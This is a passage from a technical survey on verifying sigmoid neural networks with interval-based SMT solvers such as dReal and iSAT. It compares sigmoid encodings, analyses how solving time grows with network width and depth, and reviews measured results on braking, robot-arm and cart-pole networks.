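By the same test, dReal could return delta-sat for the property y < 1.00001. Suppose splitting and narrowing have reduced x to [0.5, 0.5004]. The first neuron then lies in [0.5, 0.5004] and the second in [0.4996, 0.5], so the left side of the single-constraint query lies in [−0.00041, 0.00039]. This interval includes values above zero, so interval arithmetic cannot rule the box out. It is also only 0.0008 wide, which allows the search to stop and return delta-sat. About 20 more rounds of narrowing would have emptied the box. dReal4 stops narrowing when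 it meets a termination condition, which can happen while further narrowing is still possible, so which of the two correct answers the user gets may depend on this condition.

### Functions, parallel runs and proofs

dReal4 appears to support exp and tanh directly, but not the sigmoid. The class names in the dReal reference show that it uses the expression library of Drake, a robotics toolkit, and Drake's list of expression types includes exp and tanh but no sigmoid. The user therefore has to build the sigmoid from one of these functions.

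The programming reference lists sequential and parallel versions of dReal's interval search, and the option `--jobs` sets the number of jobs. Branch and prune suits parallel computing because separate processor cores can work on different boxes. A published dReal time is therefore hard to interpret without the number of jobs. Another option, `--polytope`, adds a contractor that works on several constraints at once, whereas the forward-backward contractor handles one at a time.

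Users have to trust an unsat answer unless the solver also supplies a proof. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, translate the solver's steps into a logical proof that a separate program can check. The dReal website shows an example using a slightly modified inequality from the Flyspeck project, which set out to verify a proof of the Kepler conjecture. dReal refuted the formula in less than a second, and the checker confirmed the proof within three seconds. But the formula has only two variables, and the checker may never finish on harder cases. The `--proof` option, which generates the proof, is missing from dReal4's list of options, so it probably belongs to an older version.

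### Compared with iSAT

iSAT's single search can alternate between truth values and intervals, whereas dReal's Boolean solver has to choose a set of constraints before the interval search begins. The difference matters for formulas with many alternatives, but hardly at all for the braking query.

The solvers differ more in what they learn from a conflict. iSAT learns clauses about bounds, which can save work in other parts of the box. dReal4 records which constraints led to the conflict and can build an explanation from them. In the standard design, this explanation keeps the Boolean solver from choosing the same constraints again, but that does not help on the braking query, where all constraints have to hold anyway. Branch and prune, as Gao and colleagues describe it, keeps only a stack of unexplored boxes, so refuting one box does not help with the next. iSAT may therefore have an advantage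 on networks, although storing and checking learned clauses also takes time and memory.

An inconclusive answer from dReal gives a stronger guarantee than one from iSAT. A delta-sat answer from dReal means that the box is within delta of satisfying every constraint, whereas a candidate solution from iSAT gives no limit on how far the box is from satisfying all the constraints together.

On the two-neuron query y ≥ 1.05, the iSAT procedure with coarse thresholds ended with a candidate solution, although a finer progress threshold would have given a proof that no solution exists. At its default delta, dReal would have to return unsat, even if each node had its own equation, because the weakened equations allow y to reach at most 1.003 and the weakened query still requires y ≥ 1.049. An iSAT user sets limits on interval widths and progress without knowing how closely the final box will satisfy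 the constraints, whereas a dReal user chooses that tolerance in advance.

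## Ways of writing the sigmoid as constraints

An interval-based SMT solver may have no sigmoid operation. Scheibler lists an exponential function among the ordinary operators of iSAT3, but neither a sigmoid nor division. Grundt and colleagues compared three ways to encode the sigmoid in iSAT. The compositional encoding builds it from existing operations, the dedicated encoding adds a new propagator to the solver, and the approximating encoding replaces the curve with boxes. The choice of encoding affects how long iSAT runs, and using boxes also affects which properties it can prove.

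### Building the sigmoid from an exponential

For a neuron with weighted sum z and output h, the compositional encoding multiplies out the fraction in h = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

1 = h · (1 + exp(−z)).

With one operation per primitive constraint, this becomes

a = −z, b = exp(a), c = 1 + b, h · c = 1.

Each neuron therefore adds three auxiliary variables and four constraints. If z lies in [−1, 2], forward propagation gives [−2, 1] for a, [0.135, 2.719] for b, [1.135, 3.719] for c and [0.268, 0.881] for h. The interval for h is the exact range of the sigmoid on [−1, 2], apart from rounding.

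The result is this tight because z occurs only once in the formula. The equation (exp(z) + 1) · h = exp(z), which Isac and colleagues use in their decidability proof, describes the same function but contains exp(z) twice. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent, so the same interval for z gives [0.043, 5.402] for h. Since h is at most 1 anyway, this adds only the lower bound of 0.043.

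The auxiliary variables also give iSAT more intervals to split, and some of these splits achieve little. If z lies in [−10, 10], b ranges from almost 0 to about 22,000. Splitting b at its midpoint is the same as splitting z at about −9.31, which leaves over 96 percent of z's interval in one part. Grundt and colleagues could not tell whether the extra splits are sometimes useful. They tried several splitting strategies, and none was clearly the best.

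### A propagator for the sigmoid

In the dedicated encoding, h = sig(z) is a single primitive constraint with no auxiliary variables. Its propagator takes intervals for z and h and returns the smallest pair of intervals that still contains every solution. Because the sigmoid always increases, the propagator only has to apply the sigmoid to the ends of z's interval to bound h, and the inverse, −ln(1/h − 1), to the ends of h's interval to bound z.

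For z in [−1, 2], one forward call gives h in [0.268, 0.881]. If another constraint then raises the lower limit of h to 0.6, one backward call gives z ≥ 0.405. The compositional encoding reaches the same bound in four steps: c ≤ 1.667, b ≤ 0.667, a ≤ −0.405 and z ≥ 0.405. The new propagator takes fewer steps but doesn't produce tighter intervals.

The propagator handles infinite endpoints by setting sig(−∞) = 0 and sig(∞) = 1. Its inverse returns −∞ for h ≤ 0 and ∞ for h ≥ 1. The propagator must also track whether each endpoint belongs to the interval. At z = 40, for example, rounding sig(z) up in double precision gives exactly 1, which the sigmoid never reaches, so the correct bound is h < 1, not h ≤ 1.

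The published pseudocode appears to swap the tests for these cases. Its forward routine tests for infinite endpoints, which the sigmoid cannot produce, while its backward routine tests for endpoints at 0 and 1. As written, the backward routine would turn h ≥ 0.5 into z > 0, losing the valid solution z = 0, h = 0.5. Swapping the tests back fixes the problem. The original implementation may not contain this mistake, but a reimplementation of the propagator based on the pseudocode would need to correct it.

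### Covering the curve with boxes

The approximating encoding removes the exponential from the formula. Grundt and colleagues cut the range from −8 to 8 into pieces of width 0.5 and write one implication for each piece, such as

if 0 ≤ z < 0.5, then sig(0) ≤ h < sig(0.5).

This gives 32 boxes. Two more cover values below −8 and values from 8 upwards, so each neuron has 34 cases. (The printed formula for the lowest box has 8 where the text has −8.) The limits on h, such as sig(0.5), are constants in the formula, so whoever writes the formula has to round them outward.

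A box of width p is at most p/4 high, as the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. At a width of 0.5, the tallest boxes are about 0.122 high, which is enough to make some true properties impossible to prove. In the two-neuron network with h1 = sig(4x − 2) and h2 = sig(2 − 4x), the sum y = h1 + h2 is always 1, and two rounds of propagation with the real sigmoid prove y < 1.2. At x = 0.5, both weighted sums are 0, and the boxes allow each neuron any value from 0.5 to just under 0.622. The values h1 = h2 = 0.61 then satisfy every implication and give y = 1.22. The query y ≥ 1.2 therefore has a solution under the box encoding, so iSAT cannot correctly return unsat, however long it runs.

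Narrower boxes would fix this example but add more cases. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) used HySAT and narrowed the boxes whenever a counterexample turned out to be spurious, whereas Grundt and colleagues kept the width fixed.

Boxes also weaken propagation, because iSAT can use the conclusion of an implication only once its condition is certain. If z lies in [−1, 2], it could be in any of seven boxes, so none of the conditions is certain and h keeps its full range [0, 1]. The solver must then split z's interval. If it always cuts at the midpoint and keeps the lower part, it needs three splits to bring z into a single box, which narrows h to [0.268, 0.378].

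The boxes work somewhat better backward, from h to z. If h is at least 0.6, iSAT rules out the lowest remaining box, over [−1, −0.5), which raises the lower bound on z to −0.5. It then rules out the box over [−0.5, 0) in the same way. It has to stop at z ≥ 0 because the box over [0, 0.5) allows values of h up to 0.622.

The table compares the encodings for a single neuron, leaving out any extra Boolean variables that iSAT creates for the implications.

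| | Dedicated | Compositional | Approximating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variables | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Arithmetic constraints | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Implications (Boolean cases) | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| h for z in [−1, 2], before any split | [0.268, 0.881] | [0.268, 0.881] | [0, 1] |
| z after adding h ≥ 0.6 | [0.405, 2] | [0.405, 2] | [0, 2] |

With 34 cases per neuron, even a 24-neuron network has 34^24, or about 10^37, combinations of boxes. iSAT can rule out many of them at once, but the dedicated and compositional encodings don't create them.

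### The sixteen braking networks

Grundt and colleagues presented their comparison at a workshop in August 2021 and published it in July 2022. They trained a braking network for every combination of four widths and four depths. The table gives the number of hidden nodes in each network and, in brackets, the number of weights implied by the layer sizes.

| Hidden layers | 12 nodes per layer | 25 nodes per layer | 50 nodes per layer | 100 nodes per layer |
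|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 (204) | 50 (750) | 100 (2,750) | 200 (10,500) |
| 3 | 36 (348) | 75 (1,375) | 150 (5,250) | 300 (20,500) |
| 4 | 48 (492) | 100 (2,000) | 200 (7,750) | 400 (30,500) |
| 5 | 60 (636) | 125 (2,625) | 250 (10,250) | 500 (40,500) |

The team used a formula to generate 200,000 training examples, with speeds of up to 83.4 metres per second on a 50-kilometre track. In the formula, the train ahead is stationary, and the distance available for braking is the gap between the trains minus a 400-metre safety distance. The correct advice is to brake if stopping within that distance requires decelerating at more than 0.7 metres per second squared.

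In each run, iSAT searched for an input for which the network advises against braking, within one of four scenarios:

- A: any input.
- B: any input in which the rear of the train ahead is further along the track than the front of the train behind.
- C: a speed above 25 metres per second and a gap of exactly 20,000 metres, with the trains at fixed positions.
- D: a speed above 25 metres per second, with both positions below 800 metres.

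In scenario C, the train has 19,600 metres to brake and needs only about 5,000, even from top speed. A well-trained network should therefore advise against braking, which makes the query satisfiable. Scenarios A and B include the inputs of C, so their queries should have solutions too. Only scenario D requires a proof, because the train has less than 400 metres to brake but needs at least 446, so braking is always correct.

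The paper describes the property in scenario D as "expected to be unsatisfied" in its setup, but reports proofs of that property in its results. The phrase presumably means that the constraints should be unsatisfiable. The networks may still get some inputs in scenario D wrong, because much of the scenario involves gaps below 400 metres and the training data contained none.

### Results of the 64 runs

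Each encoding was run on 16 networks in four scenarios, giving 64 runs with a four-hour limit each. The total times count every timeout as four hours, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Encoding | Finished | Timed out | Total time | Average per run | Average per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 28 | 4.87 days | 1.83 hours | 8 minutes |
| Compositional | 32 | 32 | 5.74 days | 2.15 hours | 18 minutes |
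| Approximating | 26 | 38 | 7.14 days | 2.67 hours | 45 minutes |

Grundt and colleagues report that the dedicated encoding did at least as well as the compositional one on every network and scenario, with the clearest advantage on long runs. It must therefore have finished all 32 runs that the compositional encoding finished. Those runs took almost ten hours in total with the compositional encoding and at most about five with the dedicated one. The difference in solving speed could be larger still, because the team apparently ran this comparison before fixing a slow step in how iSAT prepares long sums, which appear in all the encodings.

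Most of these runs give little evidence of how fast iSAT can prove a property, because about three quarters of the queries should have had solutions, and a run also counts as finished if it ends with a candidate solution. The only proofs reported from this comparison are for scenario D, on the two-layer networks with 25 and 50 nodes per layer. iSAT proved both with the dedicated encoding and with the compositional one. With the approximating encoding it proved none of the sixteen, and on those two networks it ended once with a candidate solution and once with a timeout.

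The approximating encoding took roughly ten or more times as long as the dedicated one on many runs, but it was much faster on some. One possible reason for the faster runs is that the boxes allow more solutions than the real curve does, which can make a candidate solution easier to find.

Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many cases per neuron make the Boolean part of the problem much harder, but they left testing this for future work. The single-neuron example fits their explanation, since iSAT has to determine which box z is in before it can narrow h. The example also suggests that the loss of precision contributes, because loose bounds on one layer produce loose bounds on the next. Varying the width of the boxes would be one way to study the balance between these effects, but the team dropped the approximating encoding after this comparison.

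### Whether a dedicated propagator is worth building

Despite the results in the table, the authors conclude only that their propagator can be useful, and they question whether its gain over the compositional encoding justifies the programming effort. In later runs aimed at safety proofs, the dedicated encoding again did better on the train networks but made almost no difference on networks that recognise digits. They therefore recommend a dedicated propagator only for activation functions that occur often enough in the networks being verified.

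The gain may be limited partly because most of the constraints come from the weighted sums. In the smallest braking network, the sums need about 400 primitive constraints. The 24 sigmoids add 96 more in the compositional encoding and 24 in the dedicated one, so the new propagator removes about 14 percent of all constraints. In the largest network, the sums need about 81,000 constraints and the sigmoids add 2,000 or 500, a saving of less than 2 percent. These percentages do not translate directly into solving time, because an exponential takes longer to evaluate than an addition and the solver revisits some constraints more often than others. But they suggest that a faster sigmoid would not reduce most of the work in a wide network. The routine that Scheibler and colleagues built into iSAT3 in 2015 goes further by calculating the sums as well as the sigmoids.

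The compositional encoding works for any activation function that iSAT's existing operations can express. Grundt and colleagues consider this flexibility iSAT's main strength and planned to automate the translation for a wide range of functions. Research on iSAT at Oldenburg has since moved on to other kinds of network. Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle (2023) applied the solver to LSTMs, which process sequences and normally use both sigmoid and tanh, in *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions*. Moradkhani (2024) continued the work with iSAT in a doctoral thesis, *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*. For such networks, a team must either program a propagator for each function or accept the slower compositional encoding for some of them.

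## Why time grows with width and with depth

With any of these encodings, iSAT's solving time is roughly the number of boxes it examines multiplied by the time per box. Both increase with network size. The time per box grows about as fast as the number of weights, but the number of boxes can grow thousands of times larger when the network is made four times as wide.

When a run times out, the cause is often unclear. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tested JET, an interval solver that runs on graphics processors, on nine ReLU networks with one hidden layer each. Within five minutes, JET found counterexamples for two of them and reached no answer on the other seven. Tsao and Talbot suggest two possible causes: the number of constraints grows quickly, and the intervals may be too imprecise.

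### The work in one box

Consider a network with d inputs, q outputs and L hidden layers of n nodes each. The number of weights is

dn + (L − 1)n² + qn.

The number of weights grows with the square of the width but only linearly with depth. In the five-layer braking networks, going from 12 to 100 nodes per layer multiplies the number of weights by 64. Going from two to five layers of 100 nodes multiplies it by less than four. Each weight needs about two primitive constraints, so the number of constraints grows at nearly the same rate.

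For a fixed number of nodes, a deep, narrow network has fewer weights than a shallow, wide one. With 200 hidden nodes, the braking network has 10,500 weights if the nodes are split into two layers and 7,750 if they are split into four. With many inputs, the first layer can have more weights than all the others combined. The smaller of the two digit networks that Grundt and colleagues trained has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 392 and 196 nodes. These sizes imply 386,120 weights, about 80 percent of which connect the pixels to the first hidden layer.

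A forward pass evaluates each constraint once, so its cost is proportional to these counts. Complete propagation usually takes longer, because the solver revisits constraints and stores the new bounds. In the cart example, Scheibler and colleagues gave iSAT3 one copy of the network and of the cart's equations for each step of simulated time. Every stored bound counts as a variable, so for a simple property the solver ended up with 46,907 internal variables for one step and 187,804 for three. The number of variables grew fourfold but the solving time about 320-fold, so problem size explains only a small part of the increase. The team's special routines cut the variables to 145 for one step and 361 for three.

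### Long sums

Grundt and colleagues noticed that iSAT spent a lot of time preparing formulas with long sums before the search even began. They measured this with a benchmark that asks for any solution of

y = x_0/n + x_1/n + … + x_n/n,

where every variable lies in [0, 1]. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory.

iSAT tended to nest the additions, as in ((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3. For 4,096 terms, nesting produces a tree of additions 4,095 levels deep, and recursive routines have to work through every level. Grundt and colleagues changed iSAT so that it builds balanced trees, in which it adds the terms in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. The tree for 4,096 terms then has only 12 levels.

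The change sped up the search as well as the preparation. Grundt and colleagues do not establish why, but a plausible explanation is that a new bound on one term affects every partial sum above it in the tree. If the bounds of all 4,096 terms change one after another, the solver has to recalculate about 8.4 million partial sums in the nested tree and about 49,000 in the balanced one.

Grundt and colleagues describe the preparation time before the change as exponential in the number of terms, and the solving time as exponential both before and after it. "Exponential" may be too strong. If the preparation time doubled with every 100 terms, for example, it would grow by a factor of about two trillion by the time the sum reached 4,096 terms, and no run could finish in 300 seconds. Repeatedly working through a nested sum takes time proportional to the square of its length, which would also produce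 a steep curve if each test used twice as many terms as the last.

Above 4,096 terms, iSAT ran out of memory with either kind of tree. The cause seems to be the length of a single sum rather than the size of the whole network. iSAT later proved properties of digit networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, but no node in those networks adds up more than 784 weighted inputs.

### How intervals widen from layer to layer

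The number of boxes depends on how quickly intervals widen on their way through the network. Take a node that adds up n outputs of the previous layer. If the interval of each output has a length of at most s, the interval of the weighted sum has a length of at most

(|w_1| + … + |w_n|) · s.

The weights of a node form one row of the layer's weight matrix, so the expression in brackets is the sum of the absolute values in that row. The sigmoid then shrinks the interval to a quarter of its length or less, because its slope is at most 1/4. A hidden layer therefore multiplies the length of the longest interval by at most a quarter of the layer's largest absolute row sum. For example, if each node has 12 incoming weights of 0.5 or −0.5, the absolute row sum is 6 and the layer multiplies the length by at most 1.5.

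Multiplying the factors of all layers gives a constant K for the whole network. The output interval is at most K times as long as the longest input interval. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this form for a broad class of activation functions. They conclude that for a given network, only shorter input intervals make the result more precise, and shorter intervals mean more boxes to check.

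The same factors amplify rounding errors. This hardly matters in a network with a few layers, since even a K of 10,000 turns an error of 10^-16 into only 10^-12. But Scheibler and colleagues passed intervals through up to 500 simulated steps, each with its own copy of the network. For the longest run, they replaced iSAT3's usual double-precision numbers with 1,024-bit ones.

### Lost correlation between neurons

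The output usually varies much less than K suggests, because K is calculated as if every sigmoid were at its steepest point and the nodes in a layer were independent. Interval arithmetic also treats the nodes as independent. This is the dependency problem, and *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that it particularly affects the analysis of deep networks. In an example from *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) with inputs in [1, 3] and [2, 4], plain interval propagation gives [−5, 7] for the output, while a method that tracks the dependencies gives [−1, 3].

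Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, isolate this loss by studying networks without activation functions. Two layers with weight matrices W_1 and W_2 then act like the single matrix W_2W_1. The exact length of the output interval depends on the absolute values of the entries of W_2W_1, where positive and negative terms can cancel. Layer-by-layer propagation takes the absolute values first and multiplies |W_2| by |W_1|, so no terms cancel.

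Suppose the hidden layer has 12 nodes and all weights are 0.5 or −0.5, with random signs. Each entry of |W_2||W_1| is the sum of 12 terms of 0.25, which is 3. In W_2W_1 the 12 terms have random signs, so the magnitude of their sum is typically about 0.25 · √12, or 0.87. Interval arithmetic therefore overestimates an input's influence by a factor of about 3.5. For a layer of 50 nodes the factor is about 7, and each additional hidden layer multiplies the overestimate by another such factor.

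Mao and colleagues prove that, for these linear networks before training, the ratio of the exact interval length to the calculated one falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. In their experiments, the theory's predictions also held for ReLU networks. The theory does not cover sigmoid networks, but a sigmoid network is almost linear over a small enough box, so a similar loss of precision should occur.

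A layer can turn a box of inputs into a tilted shape, which interval arithmetic encloses in a new upright box whose corners contain no actual outputs. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this loss by its standard name, the wrapping effect. Rotating a square by 45 degrees eight times returns every point to its starting position. But if we draw a new upright box around the result after each rotation, the sides grow by a factor of √2 each time and end up 16 times as long. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that interval bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers even if every layer preserves all distances.

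Splitting makes the intervals shorter but does not restore the correlation. If a box is already small, halving its sides roughly halves both the exact output interval and the calculated one, so the ratio between them stays about the same. A solver whose output intervals are ten times too long needs boxes with sides a tenth as long as it would need with exact intervals. With three inputs, that means a thousand times as many boxes. Verifiers that bound each layer with linear functions keep part of the correlation, so they need fewer splits.

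### An illustrative box count

K also gives a rough estimate of the number of boxes. Suppose the property holds with a margin m, meaning that every output the network can produce is at least m away from the forbidden outputs. Suppose also that each input ranges over an interval of length 1 and that the solver splits only the inputs. If the output interval of a box is shorter than m, it cannot contain both a real output and a forbidden one, so the solver can discard the box. Boxes with sides slightly shorter than m/K are therefore small enough, and covering the ranges of d inputs takes on the order of

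(K/m)^d

such boxes. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) restates a textbook theorem about uniform grids of this kind. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that finitely many splits achieve any desired precision, because every network with finitely many layers has a finite constant like K. Splitting therefore works in principle, but the exponent d can make the number of boxes enormous.

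The table applies the formula to networks with three inputs, one output node without a sigmoid, a margin of 0.1 and weights that are all 0.5 or −0.5. It is an illustration, not a prediction for any trained network.

| Hidden layers | Nodes per layer | K | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3.4 | 38,000 |
| 5 | 12 | 11.4 | 1.5 million |
| 2 | 50 | 58.6 | 200 million |
| 5 | 50 | 14,305 | 3 × 10^15 |

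Widening the two hidden layers from 12 to 50 nodes multiplies K by about 17 and the number of boxes by about 5,200. Going from two to five layers of 12 nodes multiplies K by only 3.4 and the number of boxes by 38. The effect of depth depends on width, because each additional hidden layer of n nodes multiplies K by n/8, which is 1.5 for 12 nodes and 6.25 for 50. Adding three layers of 50 nodes therefore multiplies the number of boxes by about 15 million. With fewer than 8 nodes per layer, adding layers would reduce the number of boxes.

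Each box also takes more work in a larger network, which widens the difference. If the solver ran one forward pass per box and spent a ten-millionth of a second on each constraint, it would need about 1.5 seconds for the network with two layers of 12 nodes and about 30 hours for the one with two layers of 50.

With the same number of nodes, a deep, narrow network can be easier or harder to verify than a shallow, wide one, depending on the sizes. With these weights, arranging 60 nodes in five layers instead of two lowers K from 21 to 11.4, so the solver needs fewer boxes. Arranging 100 nodes in four layers instead of two raises K from 58.6 to 143, so it needs more. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, report from early experiments that many small layers were generally easier than a few large ones. They used Reluplex, an SMT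 solver that distinguishes the linear cases of ReLU networks, so their observation may not apply to interval solvers.

### Where the estimate fails

Grundt and colleagues proved the braking property for a network with two layers of 50 nodes in less than four hours, compared with the estimate of 30 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable because the trained network has different weights and an unknown margin. The estimate also leaves out much of what affects a real search.

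Trained weights often get smaller as layers get wider. Common training methods start with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the weighted sums from growing with the width. If the weights in the illustration shrank at this rate as the width grew from 12 nodes to 50, the number of boxes would grow by a factor of about 72 instead of 5,200.

Interval arithmetic can also lose more or less correlation depending on how the network was trained. Mao and colleagues find that training a network to keep its interval bounds narrow brings them much closer to the true output range, but makes the network less accurate. Other training methods barely improve the bounds. Grundt and colleagues used ordinary training, so their networks probably did not benefit.

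The factor of 1/4 is far too large for neurons whose weighted sums lie well away from zero. If z lies in [4, 6], the sigmoid's output lies between 0.982 and 0.998, an interval about 32 times shorter than a factor of 1/4 would give. A layer full of such neurons, which are called saturated, can shorten intervals even if its weights are large. Intervals also stop growing once they are long, because the sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1.

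A uniform grid also splits regions that don't need splitting. Solvers such as iSAT and dReal split a box only if propagation has not ruled it out, so they can leave large boxes whole where the output is far from the forbidden region. Xiang and colleagues tried this kind of selective splitting on a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten nodes. It needed 4,095 boxes and took 21 seconds, while a uniform grid needed 111,556 boxes and took 294 seconds. For a network that predicts the position of a robot arm, the number of boxes fell from 729 to 15. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) presents a later method that also uses sample runs of the network to guide the splitting. In a robot arm example, it needed about 3 percent of the computation of an earlier approach.

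Backward propagation can make splitting unnecessary. For the two-neuron network and the property y < 1.2, the formula estimates ten boxes, from K = 2 and a margin of 0.2, but two rounds of propagation proved the property without splitting. The estimate counts only forward passes and omits anything the solver deduces from the forbidden output.

iSAT may also split hidden and auxiliary variables, which can help or hurt. If all information passes through a layer with one node, splitting that node's interval replaces a search over d inputs with a search over one variable for the layers that follow. In a wide layer, however, there are many more variables to split than there are inputs, and many combinations of their values cannot occur in the network. JET splits only the inputs because they determine everything else.

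### Inputs, input region and margin

The number of inputs affects the estimate both as the exponent d and by increasing the row sums of the first layer. Xiang and colleagues checked a digit network with 400 inputs and a single hidden layer of 25 sigmoids, but they allowed only a block of nine pixels to change. Their method needed 512 bisections for one image, about as many as it takes to halve the range of all nine pixels, which produces 2^9 = 512 boxes. Halving the ranges of all 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce about 10^236 boxes.

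A solver therefore has to prove robustness for a full image with hardly any systematic splitting of the inputs. This is possible because each pixel changes by at most 0.01, so the input intervals are narrow. If the output intervals are still too wide, splitting a few pixels makes little difference. That would fit the results of Grundt and colleagues on digits, where iSAT proved about a third of the queries and timed out on the rest.

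With only three inputs, splitting is far more effective, but the size of the input region matters more. Halving the range of every input reduces the estimate by a factor of eight. The shape of the region also matters, because the solver has to cover it with axis-aligned boxes. The braking property limits the gap between the trains to 400 metres but doesn't limit their position on the track. If the positions can range over the full 50 kilometres, the allowed inputs form a long diagonal strip.

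Cutting the rear train's position into 400-metre pieces gives 125 boxes. In each box, the position of the train ahead can still vary by 800 metres, and the gap between the trains can be as large as 800 metres. At slightly more than 20 metres per second, a train with that much room doesn't need to brake yet, so a correct network gives the forbidden advice in part of the box. Even exact output bounds would therefore not rule the box out. The solver has to use the limit on the gap again, by further splitting or by backward propagation.

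The margin matters as much as K because the formula depends only on their ratio. With three inputs, halving the margin multiplies the estimated number of boxes by eight, just as doubling K does. The estimate grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. Unlike the number of nodes, the margin is unknown before verification, and it can differ between networks trained on the same data. A large network with a wide margin can therefore be easier to verify than a small one that barely satisfies the property. This may be why iSAT proved the braking property for the network with four layers of 50 nodes but not for the one with four layers of 12.

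## Measured times with HySAT and iSAT

Network size and margin both affect solving time, and only measurements can show their combined effect. The published tests of HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3 on neural networks come mainly from groups in Genoa, Freiburg and Oldenburg. The Genoa group worked with very small networks, and the Freiburg group varied how many times in a row a controller network runs. Only the Oldenburg group systematically varied width and depth, in its braking networks.

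### HySAT and a robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella studied a network that predicts the final position of an industrial robot arm from the angles of its joints. Their first network had only three hidden nodes. HySAT accepts exponentials, but they covered the sigmoid with boxes instead, much as Grundt and colleagues later did in their approximating encoding. This leaves a Boolean combination of linear constraints, which their tool NeVer solves in a loop:

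1. HySAT searches for a violation of the property in the network with boxes.
2. If HySAT returns unsat, the property also holds for the real network, because the boxes contain the whole curve.
3. If HySAT returns a counterexample, NeVer checks whether the real network violates the property there too. If it does, the property is false.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, so NeVer makes the boxes narrower and starts again.

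The two-neuron network whose output is always 1 shows how this loop behaves. Boxes of width 0.5 allow outputs up to about 1.245, so the query y ≥ 1.2 has a spurious solution. If each refinement halves the width, the second round allows outputs only up to 1.125, which proves y < 1.2. Proving y < 1.05 takes three halvings, and y < 1.01 takes five. As with plain interval propagation, the work depends on how close the property is to being false.

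Each halving also doubles the number of boxes per node, so the 32 boxes between −8 and 8 become 1,024 after five halvings. Before any halving, three hidden nodes already have 32,768 combinations of boxes, and 20 have about 10^30. This helps explain why refinement becomes slow in small networks.

Pulina and Tacchella also proposed labeling each spurious counterexample with the correct output and adding it to the training data, so that the next round of training "repairs" the network. This could make verification easier, because a spurious counterexample often lies where the network comes close to violating the property, and retraining on it may widen the margin.

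Since the boxes remove the exponential, solvers that handle only linear arithmetic can take the same queries. Pulina and Tacchella compared several solvers on such networks in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (2011) and published a more extensive evaluation in *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012). Katz, Barrett and colleagues report in *Reluplex* (2017) that the approach could handle only small networks, with at most 20 hidden nodes. That limit applies to the box encoding and the solvers of the time, so it does not show how large a network HySAT could have verified with the exponential itself.

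### A cart and pole with iSAT3

Scheibler and colleagues checked a neural network controller that has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Every 20 milliseconds, the network receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and it returns the force to apply to the cart. The network has two hidden layers, but the paper doesn't give the number of nodes, so its results can't be used to tell how solving time grows with width.

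Scheibler and colleagues used bounded model checking, which checks what can happen within a fixed number of steps. Each step adds a copy of the network whose inputs depend on the previous copy's outputs, so adding steps loosely resembles adding layers, though the equations of motion also take up a large part of the formula. The team approximated each step by ten smaller ones, each of which evaluates the equations four times. iSAT3 has no loops, so they had to write out all ten, which gave more than 400 constraints.

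The team tested two properties. For the simple one, iSAT3 had to find which states the system can reach from a given range of inputs, which it can do mostly by forward propagation. For the complex one, it had to determine whether the system can reach a certain set of states, which requires many deductions from outputs back to inputs. The team ran each query once with the plain translation into constraints and once with the special routines for the network and the cart. Each run was limited to 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory on a computer with 2.3-gigahertz AMD processors.

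| Property | Steps | Plain: seconds | Plain: variables | Special routines: seconds | Special routines: variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 2.07 | 46,907 | 0.34 | 145 |
| Simple | 2 | 95.10 | 116,497 | 0.36 | 253 |
| Simple | 3 | 660.12 | 187,804 | 0.40 | 361 |
| Simple | 4 | timeout | 258,198 | 0.43 | 469 |
| Simple | 5 | timeout | 311,794 | 0.47 | 577 |
| Simple | 10 | out of memory | 16.7 million | 0.70 | 1,417 |
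| Simple | 50 | out of memory | 16.8 million | 3.01 | 6,937 |
| Simple | 100 | out of memory | 16.8 million | 5.94 | 13,837 |
| Simple | 500 | out of memory | 16.7 million | 75.32 | 69,037 |
| Complex | 1 | 6.06 | 49,189 | 0.41 | 192 |
| Complex | 2 | 78.04 | 107,691 | 0.48 | 330 |
| Complex | 3 | timeout | 193,361 | 0.98 | 477 |
| Complex | 4 | timeout | 258,535 | 2.88 | 637 |
| Complex | 5 | timeout | 341,588 | 3.80 | 775 |
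| Complex | 10 | timeout | 725,342 | 1.74 | 1,434 |

With the plain translation, iSAT3 handled at most three steps, or 60 milliseconds of motion. Going from one step to two multiplied the solving time for the simple property by 46, and going from two to three multiplied it by another seven. Three measurements are too few to tell whether the growth is exponential.

The special routines made the first step six times faster, the second 264 times and the third 1,650 times. With them, iSAT3 checked the simple property over 500 steps, or ten seconds of motion. Going from 50 to 100 steps roughly doubled the time. Going from 100 to 500 multiplied it by almost 13, but the 500-step run also used 1,024-bit precision instead of 128-bit, which slows every calculation.

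Part of the gain may come from the routines for the cart's equations, which the team did not test separately from the routine for the network. A user checking a network without a cart can expect some benefit from a network routine, but the table does not show how much.

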